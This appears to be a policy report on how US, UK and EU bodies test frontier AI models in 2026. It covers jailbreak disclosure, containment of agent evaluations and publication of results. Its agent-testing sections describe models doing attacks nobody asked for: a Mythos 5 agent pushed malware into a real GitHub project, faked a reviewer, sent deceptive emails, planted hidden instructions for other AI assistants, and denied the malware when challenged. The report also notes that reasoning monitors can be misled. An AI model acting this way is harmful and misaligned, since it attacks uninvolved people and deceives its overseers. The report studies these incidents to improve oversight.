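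A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts gives more protection against attacks that need many successes than against those that need only one. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, which would be worrying if a single answer were dangerous. A long cyber attack is harder because the attacker would need many successes and could lose the account along the way.

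CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, the shutdown is harder to justify on technical grounds. CAISI hasn't published an assessment that would settle this, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary and the government's decision to lift the controls.

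The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, and calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but hinders more programmers, including those trying to fix security holes. OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff with GPT-5.6. A government that checks only whether a jailbreak still works will tend to push companies towards wider margins, because it won't see the harmless work those margins block.

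### Reports from people outside government

Most people who find a jailbreak don't meet regularly with the developer. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Many of these companies don't build frontier models, but the leading developers have gaps too.

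*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. The two companies' bounties for CBRN weaknesses require participants to sign confidentiality agreements that can remain in force after the weakness is fixed. The terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have.

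In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and the company might have acted without telling him. But someone who reports a weakness and hears nothing can't check whether it was fixed, and may be tempted to publish the jailbreak to force a fix.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and leads the AI Office's CBRN contract. He and Barton-Cooper write that, despite those contacts, companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a repair. They add that companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, because acknowledging a dangerous weakness creates a record that could help someone sue them later.

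Google objects for a different reason. It argues that a conventional disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because they need long-term work across several fields, and it directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Google is right that one patch rarely solves the underlying problem, but that is a weak reason to refuse a detailed report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a few examples can sometimes help a developer block a whole class of attacks.

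They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected company and agree a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center, at an American university institute, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI vulnerability reports to the center, but companies can still decline to take part in the center's process.

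Government pressure may already have improved one reporting channel. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a cyber programme to anyone, without requiring a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover CBRN risks, where stricter terms still apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference in terms better than the severity of the risks does, and the programme's timing supports their view.

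### If a developer does not fix a weakness

UK AISI can warn ministers or the public that a weakness exists, but it can't order a fix or delay a launch. Publicity could embarrass a developer into acting. However, UK AISI didn't name the developers in its comparison of safeguards, so customers couldn't put pressure on the company whose safeguards failed in ten minutes.

CAISI can't order a repair either, but the US Commerce Department showed with Fable 5 that it can take a model away from customers within hours and wait for a new safeguard. This probably got Anthropic's attention faster than any test report could have. Developers usually get the evidence and a chance to reproduce the problem before anyone imposes a penalty, but here the penalty came first. Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes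 Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

The treatment of GPT-5.6 makes the American standard hard to understand. OpenAI launched it broadly in July with the administration's approval, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected more. Fable 5 had gone offline over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. Officials may have had good reasons that they didn't publish, such as a difference in what the two models could do. Without a published threshold, developers can't know which unfixed weaknesses will lead to a shutdown.

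The European Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw its model, usually after an evaluation. This gives it the clearest legal route to getting a weakness fixed, but it is not publicly known to have found a jailbreak and had it fixed. Providers' duty to report serious incidents may not cover a jailbreak that testers find before anyone misuses it, so the AI Office may not learn about it unless it asks.

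The US, UK and EU can't get an open-weight model fixed once people have downloaded it, because the developer can't update those copies. The developer has to build in whatever protection it can before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

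## Testing whether agents overstep, and containing the tests

Safeguard tests assume that a person wants harmful help from a model. An AI agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, because it chooses its own steps towards a goal and may take one that its user would have forbidden. OpenAI treats these as two separate routes to severe cyber harm in its safety work on GPT-6 Astra. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the unrequested kind "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

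Capability evaluations don't show well whether an agent will overstep, because the testers order the model to attack and measure how far it gets. To learn what an agent does unprompted, they have to give it a permitted task and see whether it stays within its limits when the task gets difficult. A skilled hacking agent that ignores its limits could harm strangers even when its user is careful, whereas one that respects them is dangerous mainly when a criminal uses it.

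Testers can study whether agents overstep by using simulations, where the agent seems able to reach the outside world but can't. According to AISI's list of publications, the institute had tested three of Anthropic's Claude models for misaligned behaviour by November 2025. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an isolated environment without internet access, in which the testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The simulation included imitation software projects outside the scope of the task.

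The institute counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people trust and install. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

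Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, since a human supervisor could have said no. But the reply arguably left the decision to the model, which would make the 29.2% an imperfect measure of disobedience. UK AISI also tried clearer instructions, which limited the task to named systems inside the local environment. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target, so ambiguous instructions may explain some of the attacks but not all of them.

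The figures don't show how often Astra would attack outsiders in its ordinary work. The testers gave it a hacking task, told it that other attempts had failed and removed the filters that OpenAI designed to block such attacks. The model may also have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated, which could have distorted the result in either direction. To complete an attack, Astra had to fool a simulated reviewer, who may have been easier to fool than a real one.

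OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can overstep less often across a wide range of work and still go further than its predecessor in one particular situation. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

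UK AISI concluded that knowing about past incidents is valuable for designing such tests, but called finding entirely new kinds of failure an urgent, unsolved problem. It had good reason to look for this kind of attack, because agents in one of its own evaluations had attempted one on the live internet that summer.

### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems but not from the internet.

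In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs (about 21% of its runs), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run (about 3%). The runs were not independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left account credentials and instructions in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, for a way to solve the challenge. It mistook a real project for part of the exercise because some names happened to match, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent then proposed a change to the project's code that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malware. It created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the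 change, and sent emails under false names to press the maintainers to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to make other people's AI coding assistants run the malware.

When another GitHub user warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent denied it. It then replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have corrected a mistake. The maintainer rejected the change.

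The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent about whether any of this was real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the agent first ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table", but later wrote that the consequences were "genuine" and carried on. According to iTnews, the agent apparently accepted that GitHub was real but decided that the two developers were part of the test.

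GPT-5.6 Sol didn't contact anyone in this way, but OpenAI (2026) says the model used credentials that another developer's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside network providers, and put a server carrying attack code on the public internet. The server was meant for a machine inside the range. It didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. However, the agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where a suspicious user had opened the malicious code, according to a diagram from the technical report that Willison (2026) describes. The outcome could have been worse if the user had opened the code on an ordinary computer.

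### Detection and disclosure

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

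The response was quick, but the alert came late. The timeline of the main attack covers 34.5 hours. The agent had time to deny the accusation and swap the code, so a member of the public probably noticed the malware before UK AISI did.

UK AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day, with a 35-page technical report. Before publishing, it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it had missed, and iTnews reports that it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of its report.

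Obsolete called the technical report "admirably thorough", but questioned why UK AISI was running such a test without better live monitoring and internet controls four days after OpenAI disclosed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The institute accepts much of this criticism. It says it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

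Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing classifiers. These conditions made the attacks possible but don't fully explain them, because the other five models took no unsanctioned action in the remaining 44 runs. UK AISI identified further causes in the task itself. The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it gave no rules for using the internet and didn't forbid deceiving people. In some runs, a configuration error made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. Yet agents overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

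### Why Mythos 5 kept going

UK AISI tested whether Mythos 5 attacked real people only because it had mistaken them for part of the exercise, and published the results on 23 October. The institute gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often even after the testers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation.

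Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. It tended to conclude wrongly that the targets were simulated, and it never made the opposite mistake. UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards whatever let the model continue with the task. Mythos 5 did this more often than less capable Anthropic models.

Anthropic published a separate analysis on the same day. In replays from a particular point in the July transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0–13% of the time, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% applies to an agent that had already reached that point, so it isn't the chance of an attack during an average test. Still, all four models faced similar conditions and Mythos 5 behaved very differently, which suggests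 that a developer's training can greatly influence the behaviour.

The main weakness of the replays is that no tester would let a model attack a real person again, so a model that suspected a simulation was probably right, whatever was in the edited summary. This could explain why the extra information had so little effect, but not why the model called the attack harmful when asked and then carried it out. UK AISI also cautions that written reasoning can't fully show what caused a model's actions, and that its analysis covers only cyber evaluations.

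### What a testing body has to decide

Testers first decide whether to connect the test to the internet. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so an isolated test may underestimate what a model can do. With a connection, though, the agent's mistakes can affect people outside the test. After July, UK AISI said that staff would have to justify internet access in each case and that its cyber ranges would get finer network controls. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports a stricter policy, saying that the institute decided to run future evaluations without internet access.

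As a compromise, finer controls can allow downloads from approved sites and block everything else. But the July attack took place on GitHub, which a tester might well want to approve as a source of tools. The controls would have to let an agent read such a site without posting on it.

A test that UK AISI published on 1 December suggests that an evaluation can be demanding even in full isolation. Without internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models built or repaired their own tools. A weaker model might depend more on downloads, and its score in isolation might then understate its ability.

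Zero Energy also had a misconfigured router, which let the models start further inside the network than the testers intended. This error made the results harder to interpret, but it couldn't lead an agent to a third party's system because internet access was off.

Testers need to check that a test environment is isolated before relying on it. Irregular, a private company that tests models for developers, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar failures in tests that outside firms ran or hosted. Meta now plans to require independent verification that a test environment is isolated.

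The choice about safeguards is harder, because a government needs to know what a model can do without them. UK AISI ran its test with the classifiers off, which removed a layer of protection. Leaving them on would have taught it more about the public product but less about what an attacker could do after getting round the defences. Anthropic says the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the July behaviour. If the developer agreed to set the classifiers to raise an alarm without blocking anything, a tester might be able to see what the model can do unblocked and still have some protection.

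Live monitoring can stop an agent before it does much damage, but it costs money, and false alarms interrupt legitimate runs. People can't do all the monitoring, because runs are long and a testing body may have dozens going at once. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the July attack, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Monitoring network traffic avoids this problem, and a traffic alert exposed the agent in July.

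The European Commission has another reason to build its own monitoring. If it ordered a provider to switch off its logs, the provider would find it harder to notice an agent exceeding its limits.

Testers monitoring an agent also need a rule for when to stop the run. If the agent has a live connection, the safest rule is to stop at its first contact with anything out of scope, though testers then lose the rest of the run and perhaps a result they needed before a launch. In a sealed simulation, they can let the agent continue, since its later actions are what they want to study. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on stopping conditions with outside testers, along with the rules for internet access and reduced safeguards.

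Finally, a testing body has to decide whom to tell, and when. UK AISI discovered the incident on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI for six days. The delay gave AISI time to review all 122 runs, and it may not have known at first that an OpenAI model was involved. Telling developers at once would let them check whether the same model was misbehaving in other tests, even if some early details turned out to be wrong. The people an agent has targeted need the earliest warning, because they may still have its malware.

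Publishing the incident caused UK AISI some embarrassment, but it gave other testers a detailed account of what to avoid. The institute had largely investigated itself, so it planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic made a similar arrangement for its own incidents, giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

Such disclosures may come to depend less on goodwill in Britain. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Their value will depend on which organisations have to report. That month, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for further measures, including an incident registry and containment standards for the whole industry.

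### Containment rules in the United States and the European Union

UK AISI had published containment tools before July, including an August 2025 kit for isolating agents and a March 2026 benchmark that measures whether agents can break out. These tools were meant to address breakouts, but no agent in the July incident broke out of its virtual machine, because the testers had already given it a way onto the internet.

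It is less clear what containment rules the US centre and the AI Office follow, or how much of them is public. The US and the EU both belong to NAAIMES, but its advice to cut off unneeded internet access doesn't yet cover agents. Even if it had, it would have allowed UK AISI's July test, because the institute's staff believed the agents needed the internet for tools.

The Commission's outside experts must maintain security protocols, but an expert could protect a provider's secrets from intruders and still neglect to protect third parties from the model. This risk is pressing for the AI Office because one of its six contractors will supply the software on which the others test agents. A single configuration error in that software could affect tests in several fields, much as one faulty environment at Irregular affected several developers. The Commission would then have to explain the same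 kind of incident it has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about.

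## Reporting results to governments and the public

Testers can report a result to the developer, ministers, security agencies, other governments or the public. These recipients can do different things with it, so they need different versions.

| Recipient | What it can do with a result | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fix the weakness or delay the launch | Enough detail to reproduce the problem |
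| Ministers | Restrict a model, propose a law or pay for defences | How serious the danger is and how sure the testers are |
| Security agencies | Warn hospitals or power companies and watch for similar attacks | Technical details, often classified |
| Other governments | Prepare their own defences or check the finding | Methods and scores |
| The public | Choose between products, repeat the research, criticise the company or the government | The model's name, the main result and the test conditions |

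The developer normally gets the fullest report of the results, because only it can fix the model. Executive Order 14409 may have created an exception. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Republican Ted Budd reads the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If he is right, a company could learn that its model counts as a covered frontier model without being told what the model did in testing.

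### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes more about individual models than the American centre or the AI Office. In 2026 it published reports on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, and an account of its own July incident. Nearly all of that year's reports on named models concern hacking or the behaviour of agents. The institute is more guarded about biological weapons and about how easily safeguards fail. For instance, it did not name the two systems when it compared how long their safeguards held.

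This difference is sensible because someone who wants help with a pathogen would like to know which company has the weakest filters. Reporting that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking was safer, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners. The institute could help customers without helping attackers by naming systems once their developers have replaced them.

Other results reach the public only as trends. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of testing. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, cautioned that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks. Trends help readers understand where AI is heading, but they wouldn't help a hospital much in choosing between two models. Ministers can get more specific advice in private. Prime Minister Burnham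 had the institute publish one example, its briefing letter to him.

It isn't publicly known whether UK AISI's agreements let developers review or delay a report. The Astra report's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that the company either had no veto or chose not to use one. OpenAI learned of its model's part in the July incident only a day before publication, which left little time to negotiate over the text. That case was unusual, though, because the institute was mainly reporting its own mistakes. A developer that provides access voluntarily may also influence reports without any formal right to do so, and outsiders cannot count the reports that UK AISI decided not to write.

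### The developer's account and the government's

Developers often describe outside testing in a system card, the safety document they publish with a model. OpenAI and UK AISI each published an account of Astra's testing. Astra appeared safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests across a wide range of work, but more dangerous in UK AISI's simulations, where it made unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs.

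Someone who read only UK AISI's report or only OpenAI's card could easily get the wrong idea about the new model, Astra. UK AISI published its report after the launch, so the first customers had to rely on OpenAI's card, which OpenAI later made more cautious. UK AISI's report also noted, in OpenAI's favour, that Astra often asked for permission first.

OpenAI's account of the safeguard tests of GPT-5.6 is the only public one. OpenAI was fairly candid in the system card, disclosing that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round. But the institute's list of publications has no report devoted to that model, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI left out anything important. American findings are even harder to trace. The system cards that Transformer checked credit no vulnerabilities to CAISI, and CAISI hasn't published its own assessments of GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

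### How the American reports stopped

The publication halt began in early June 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, cites unnamed people who said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments. The halt was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued to test models internally.

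| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes CAISI's director, Collin Burns, and Chris Fall replaces him |
| May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then takes the announcement down |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| 26 June | Senator Budd asks the White House to let CAISI publish |
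| July | Fall resigns; CAISI publishes its GLM-5.2 report and, with UK AISI, the Kimi K3 assessment |
| August | Democrats in both chambers of Congress send questions |
| 12 October | News of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House |
| 8 November | Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing research |

The Associated Press article says Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped. Some accounts seem to have mistaken this for the date of the halt, but Budd had already asked in June.

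The July reports are harder to explain. The halt probably hadn't expired when UK AISI and CAISI released the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, because the administration didn't finish its testing framework until about 1 August. An exception for Chinese models is more likely. The GLM-5.2 report also concerned a Chinese model, and NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which its Chinese developer released on 14 August. The president's AI Action Plan asks CAISI to evaluate models from China, and an official worried about revealing the weaknesses of American models would have less reason to block reports on Chinese ones.

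The claim that the centre has stopped publishing research is therefore too broad for the whole period since June. NIST's list also includes a guide to preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which carries the centre's new name and so was issued after the September renaming. The Associated Press article could still have been accurate when it was published, because the guide may have come out later.

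The halt changed less for American models than it seems. CAISI had not published a separate assessment of an American model for about 18 months before the order to stop, and its comparisons with Chinese models continued into July. The change in June was that White House officials were deciding what a civilian measurement institute could publish. Political difficulties had arisen earlier, and The Decoder reports that a former NIST employee said releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden.

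Even the permitted reports seem to have become narrower. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Citing press reports, he complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan directs the centre to study these subjects but to publish "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion over what to release. It is unclear whether CAISI stopped running these tests or only stopped releasing the results.

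### Questions from Congress

Budd broadly supports the administration's approach. In his letter, he agreed that the NSA should help to secure critical systems, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent another U.S. Senate letter (2026) to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. They mainly asked about limits on access to models, after the Fable 5 shutdown and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their request for an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary". Testers could report their results in the same way, publishing the main finding and putting the dangerous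 details in the annex.

Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of CAISI's directors, the deletion of the May announcement and the block on reports. He wanted answers by 1 September. There is no known public reply to any of the three letters.

The White House has also avoided the question when reporters asked. In June a spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross. In November it didn't answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the centre, and instead sent a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

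Freedom-of-information requests haven't achieved much more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross' office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress will have a stronger way to request information from January, when these chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. The administration could still resist by claiming that the material is classified or that the president's advisers need confidentiality.

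### Who controls the American centre

CAISI has spent little of 2026 under a permanent director. Burns lasted four days. Fall left after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since run the centre as acting director. Khanna first writes that Fall resigned, but later in the same letter asks why the White House "abruptly ousted" both men. There is much firmer evidence that the White House forced Burns out.

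The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November may date from around April, when, according to a Commerce official cited by CNA, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to help manage the centre. The three officials due to move to the White House would report to the same two men. A White House official said the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

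Critics have grounds to worry about this arrangement, because Cairncross also reportedly ordered the halt. Kratsios doubted the centre's work long before the halt. In July 2025 he said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into a safety-testing agency, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to focus on standards and measurement science and leave evaluations to industry. He may have changed his mind since Mythos, but staff who bring him an alarming result can't be sure he has.

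The White House's argument for closer ties has some merit. CAISI's test results seem to have had little influence on the decision to shut down Fable 5, and officials with better access to the president's advisers might have had more. The British example also suggests a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The difference from the United States is that British ministers are not known to have stopped the institute from publishing its assessments.

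A bill in the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American centre into law, making it harder for a president to abolish the centre or quietly give its work to another agency. It wouldn't necessarily protect the reports. NIST's current task list for the centre includes leading evaluations and working with intelligence agencies, but not publishing the findings, so a law that copied the list wouldn't require publication either.

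### What the European public can learn

The EU has strong powers to obtain information and strict rules about keeping it secret. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else applying the law, to protect trade secrets and source code. They must also protect information that could harm an investigation or public security if disclosed. Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to publish the result of an evaluation.

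The tender contractors' new tests will stay private to the Commission, so outside researchers won't be able to check whether they are sound or run them on other models. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the company under investigation can see much of the evidence, but customers and researchers have no such right. They can request documents under the EU's general transparency rules, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

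The public would therefore learn about an evaluation mainly from its consequences. People would notice if a model disappeared from the European market, and a company's court challenge to a fine would make some of the evidence public. An evaluation that found nothing wrong might never become public, which would also be unfortunate for a provider that wanted to show customers the result.

The Code of Practice partly makes up for this by asking companies that have signed it to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The companies write the summaries themselves and can leave out sensitive details. Readers, unlike the AI Office, can't compare a summary with the full report.

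All this is still untested, because the Commission isn't known to have opened an evaluation. So far the public has learned about its work mainly from officials' remarks and press leaks.

### How much should stay secret?

Secrecy is easiest to defend when a report would help an attacker, but a report can be useful without including the attack method. UK AISI gave the rate of Astra's attacks and described their general form without publishing instructions for carrying them out. Testers can also delay publication until the developer has had time to fix the problem.

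Test contamination is a good reason to withhold a test's questions but a much weaker reason to withhold its scores. Scale AI published DualChem's headline scores without the questions. Outsiders can't repeat the test without them, but a second government could do so on their behalf if the two institutes trust each other with the questions.

Developers' willingness to share is a more serious concern in the US and the UK, where access depends on consent. A company that expects bad publicity might supply its next model late, or only with the safeguards on. The evidence from Britain is fairly reassuring, because UK AISI published the unflattering Astra results in September and was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by December. In June, OpenAI also lobbied for a stronger CAISI, which was then known for publishing reports, though mostly ones critical of Chinese competitors. None of this shows what developers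 would do if a government published every bad result about them.

The administration's own concern is national security. A foreign intelligence service could use a detailed ranking of American models to decide which one to steal, and the results of classified tests could reveal what the government knows about real attackers. This is a stronger reason to withhold the details of a test than to hide that it took place. Companies already advertise which of their models are best at hacking, so a foreign spy would learn very little from knowing that the government had tested one.

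People who want governments to publish more of their test results argue from accountability. The Associated Press (AP) compares AI with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests and shares the data with the public. The comparison has limits, because details of how a safeguard fails help attackers in a way that crash data doesn't. But it fits the decisions that governments base on tests. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the AP that officials should explain these decisions in public. He also worries that treating model safety as a national-security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

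The five senators argue that customers may choose a Chinese model if they think a "black-box" process can cut off an American one without warning. Their complaint was about access, but it also applies to test results, because buyers who know why the government restricted a model can judge whether the one they use is likely to be restricted too.

Publication can also protect testers from political pressure, because a finding is harder to bury or rewrite once it is public. This works only if officials can't choose which findings are published. Selective publication, such as the American centre's run of reports on Chinese models, may mislead people more than publishing nothing would, since each report can be accurate while the collection gives a one-sided picture.

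There are also objections to a general duty to publish. Testers who know that journalists will read their reports may write more cautiously, and ministers may then get less useful advice. Readers can also misunderstand a figure such as 29.2% if they overlook the test conditions. Separate private briefings would deal with the first problem, and describing the test conditions clearly would reduce the second.

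A reasonable rule would require a short public notice for every model a government tests, domestic or foreign. The notice would give the model's version, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts, the main result and whether the developer had fixed any serious weakness. Officials could delay the notice for a fixed period if they recorded a reason, and could keep test methods and questions secret for longer. None of the three governments is known to have such a rule.

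## Judging whether a programme reduces risk

Evidence of a testing programme's value comes in five levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. Tests run: the public body examined some models.
2. New weaknesses found: its testers discovered something the developer didn't know.
3. Weaknesses fixed: the developer made a repair, and the attack no longer works.
4. Decisions changed: a company or government delayed, restricted or altered a release because of the results.
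5. Harm reduced: attackers got less help, or fewer people were hurt, than would have been the case without the programme.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 systems by December 2025 | Mythos, by agreement |
| New weaknesses found | Several, including two in ChatGPT Agent | Dozens | Unclear, since the AI Office needn't publish results |
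| Weaknesses fixed | Yes, mostly on the developers' word | Yes, mostly on the developers' word | No publicly known case |
| Decisions changed | Yes, but the role of the tests is unclear | Ministers' decisions, but no known delay to a release | No known Article 92 evaluation to base one on |
| Harm reduced | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Large numbers at the lower levels can mislead. In his review of 2025, Beaumont writes that the competition UK AISI run with Gray Swan identified 62,000 "vulnerabilities", but this figure counts successful attempts, many of which reused the same attack. He also mentions dozens of vulnerabilities from biological red-teaming, and these may have mattered more.

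Praise for a programme can also rest on evidence that it is well run rather than evidence that it reduces risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI "highly effective" and cite the vulnerabilities it has found, the non-profits that use its tools and the technical talent it has brought into government. The tools and recruits show that the institute is well run. Only the vulnerabilities are evidence of whether models became safer, and even they don't show what would have happened without the institute.

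### The missing comparison

Developers test their own models, hire private firms to test them and pay bounties to people who report weaknesses. A government finding therefore reduces risk only if everyone else would have missed the weakness or found it later.

Suppose UK AISI reports a jailbreak a week before a model's launch, and the developer fixes it. If the developer's own team would have found the jailbreak three days later, the institute has brought the fix forward by three days on a model the public can't use yet. If the team wouldn't have found it until three months after launch, the institute has denied attackers up to three months of use. In either case, the institute would record one weakness found and fixed.

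The ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities are fairly good evidence that government testers can add something to a developer's own testing. By one account, OpenAI's engineers thought the flaws were unexploitable until CAISI showed otherwise. GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, even though OpenAI had run a very large automated search and hired four private testing organisations. An outsider can't tell how much UK AISI added without knowing how many of those jailbreaks the others had also found.

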